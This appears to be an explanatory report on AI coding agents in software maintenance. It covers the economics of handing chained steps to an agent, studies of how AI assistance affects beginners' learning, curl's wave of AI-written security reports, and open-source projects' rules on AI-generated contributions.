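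Suppose a dependency update has two steps, finding the code that the new version affects and editing it. A developer can do the search by hand in 8 minutes and the edits in 40 minutes. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 10 minutes per attempt, whether the agent does one step or both. The agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and the developer repeats any failed attempt.

```text
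search by hand, agent edits:   8 + 10/0.9       = 19.1 minutes
agent does both:               10/(0.9 × 0.9)   = 12.3 minutes
```

Developers can stop doing a step even though they are still better at it than the agent. If the search were a separate job, the developer would do it by hand, because the agent would take longer, at 11.1 minutes on average. But handing both steps to the agent is faster, because it removes a check.

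The theory also predicts sudden changes. With these numbers, the developer should keep doing the search until the agent gets it right about 58% of the time. An improvement from 30% to 55% would not change who does the search, but a small further improvement would move the whole step to the agent.

The example assumes that checking the edits also reveals a bad search, which often isn't true in maintenance. In the dependency upgrades that Luo and colleagues tested, agents commonly changed some of the affected files and missed others. A reviewer who looks only at the changed files won't notice the ones the agent missed. If the developer has to repeat the eight-minute search to be sure, each attempt takes 18 minutes and the chain averages 22.2 minutes, longer than searching by hand. Good tests would make the chain worthwhile again, because they can expose a missed file without a second search.

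Chains can also change who does the work. Suppose a programmer who earns $60 an hour edits the code in four hours and spends another hour explaining the change to a tester, who earns $40 an hour and needs three hours. The upgrade costs $420. In the theory, pay rises with every skill a job requires, so one employee who could do both parts by hand would earn $100 an hour and cost $700 for seven hours of work. The company therefore keeps the two jobs separate.

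If an agent can edit the code and then test it itself, the company needs only someone to supervise it. Two hours of the programmer's time would cost $120, and the programmer wouldn't have to explain anything to a colleague. The tester's part of the upgrade is no longer a separate job, even if the agent tests no better than the tester did.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on a US database of occupations and records of how people use Anthropic's models. The steps that people give to AI tend to be next to each other. In occupations where the steps suited to AI are scattered, people use AI for fewer of them. People are also more likely to give AI a particular kind of step if they give it the neighbouring ones. These results fit the theory, but the researchers had to rely on a GPT model's estimate of the order of steps in each occupation, and the data don't show any firm redrawing its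 jobs.

### What beginners learn from routine work

Teams often give newcomers small fixes and updates, partly to help them learn the code. If agents take over this work, newcomers may lose their easiest way to learn it.

How much a beginner loses by leaving maintenance to an agent depends on the task. Renaming `Image.ANTIALIAS` teaches them almost nothing about the caption program. A beginner who replaces `getsize` by hand, sees the caption run off the photo and finds out why learns how the program positions text. If an agent gets the replacement right the first time, the beginner sees only a few changed lines.

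Nobody seems to have tested this by following beginners on a real codebase for a year or more. In the closest experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o-based AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

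Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it was largest on questions about finding errors. Those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors. This matters for maintenance because someone who supervises an agent mainly has to notice when its code is wrong.

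The results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Questions at first, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
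| It wrote the code, then answered questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious participants may have learned more whichever approach they used. If the approach itself made the difference, learning more took little extra time. People who asked only about concepts scored 26 points higher than those who let the assistant write everything, and took two and a half minutes longer.

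Of the experiment's 52 participants, whom Anthropic calls "mostly junior", 29 had at least seven years' coding experience. They were learning a new library, as developers do in a migration, rather than somebody else's program. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

The assistant was also a chat window rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people have to think less about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this. People who used coding agents did better on the initial task than people who used chatbots, but their understanding of their code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They were no better at extending the code afterwards, yet they preferred the agents. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well, so a manager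 who judged them by their code alone would not notice the difference in understanding.

### Whether agents can teach

AI can also help people learn, if they use it to understand something rather than to avoid the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments, most of them outside programming. In a supervised trial of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

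By contrast, in other trials in the review, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's immediate work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

Some tools are designed to encourage better habits. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes meant to build understanding, and *AgentForge* (2026) describes a role-playing platform where novices work with several agents to learn how a team divides up, reviews and checks its work. Such tools could teach the supervision that now fills Smith's days. But a junior developer with a deadline has a reason to switch off a learning mode, so employers may have to set aside time for learning.

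Junior developers could also learn by reviewing agents' changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) notes that code review spreads knowledge as well as catching faults. But a senior colleague would probably have to review the same changes too, and reviewers are already short of time.

Many developers think AI is already harming their careers. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in the US and four European countries by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy. Nearly half said AI is making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it is already harming their own progress. They mentioned too little hands-on learning and the time they spend verifying AI's work. The survey did not measure how much AI has held anyone back, and a weak job market could also make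 it harder to advance.

### Curl and the flood of security reports

Volunteers maintain much of the code that companies rely on, and AI has made it easy for strangers to send them work. The best-documented case is curl, a tool and library for transferring data. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools.

In 2025, many of the vulnerability reports that curl received were written by AI and described made-up vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, shows one in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). That report describes a crash in a function that doesn't exist. The share of reports about real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

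False reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). Ending cash rewards in January may have helped, but better models probably did too, since people used AI for all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the months before October. Most of these reports are accurate, though far too long.

More accurate reports have made the problem harder. Curl received three or four reports a week when Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described its security team of seven. In one week of October 2026, it received about ten a day, roughly 20 times as many (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the good ones take longest. At three hours each, ten reports would take each member of a seven-person team more than four hours a day.

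The project has tried several remedies.

| Date in 2026 | What curl did |
|---|---|
| End of January | Stopped paying rewards and moved reports to GitHub |
| 1 March | Moved reports back to the security platform HackerOne, still without rewards |
| July | Accepted no security reports for a month |
| October | Limited each contributor to two open pull requests |
| 26 October | Began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public |

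*curl security moves again* (2026) acknowledges that the move to GitHub was a mistake. Handling reports in public is riskier because attackers see the weakness sooner, although outsiders can now help to assess a report and correct the fix. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts this risk only for less serious problems, which made up over 90% of reports in recent years.

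Many of the reports describe combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. But curl can't dismiss every low-severity vulnerability, because if it refuses to list a real one in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

### When AI-found bugs help

According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg could cite over 100 AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. By June 2026, AISLE's tool had found six vulnerabilities in curl, including the oldest yet reported in the project.

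The most detailed results come from a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. Curl signed up in October 2026, and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted them as follows:

- Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was the wrong way round, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

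Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix, which is a very good rate. But users had never run into these bugs, so fixing them may not improve anyone's experience much. By 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs were still pending, and the team had not yet analysed 23 others that the service had classed as ordinary from the start.

Some of the fixes that came with the reports were nearly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Better fixes might not save the most time, because according to Stenberg's slides, a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes longer, and the scanner was wrong about this in most cases. A tool that judged severity well would help maintainers more than one that found another 45 bugs.

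### Closing the door to unwanted changes

Curl's limit on pull requests followed a steep rise in changes made with AI. Stenberg doesn't object to AI if the changes are good, but suspects that some contributors paste in long AI-written explanations because they don't understand what their agent did. His suspicion is another reason to doubt that the longer descriptions in Awan's study help reviewers.

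*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) gives examples of other popular projects with stricter rules. The database project rqlite may close apparent AI slop, meaning careless AI-generated work, without comment. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, received unrequested features of a thousand lines and now asks people to get approval before they submit a change. PocketBase temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators.

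Most projects with a policy on AI don't ban it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 78% of the policies examined allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require a person to be involved and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

The amount of AI slop is hard to measure because maintainers use the label for different things. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined maintainers' reasons for using it. Some changes were of poor quality or an unreasonable size, and others broke a project's rules. But some maintainers reject AI-generated code on principle, and others gave no reason except that a change looked AI-generated, so a count of these labels includes some sound code.

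The rules can also keep out people who would have become useful contributors. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) warns that they may make it harder for legitimate contributors to take part, and newcomers are likely to be affected most because maintainers have no record of their work. A student who wants to learn a codebase by fixing a small bug may find that an agent has already fixed it, or that the project no longer accepts changes from strangers.
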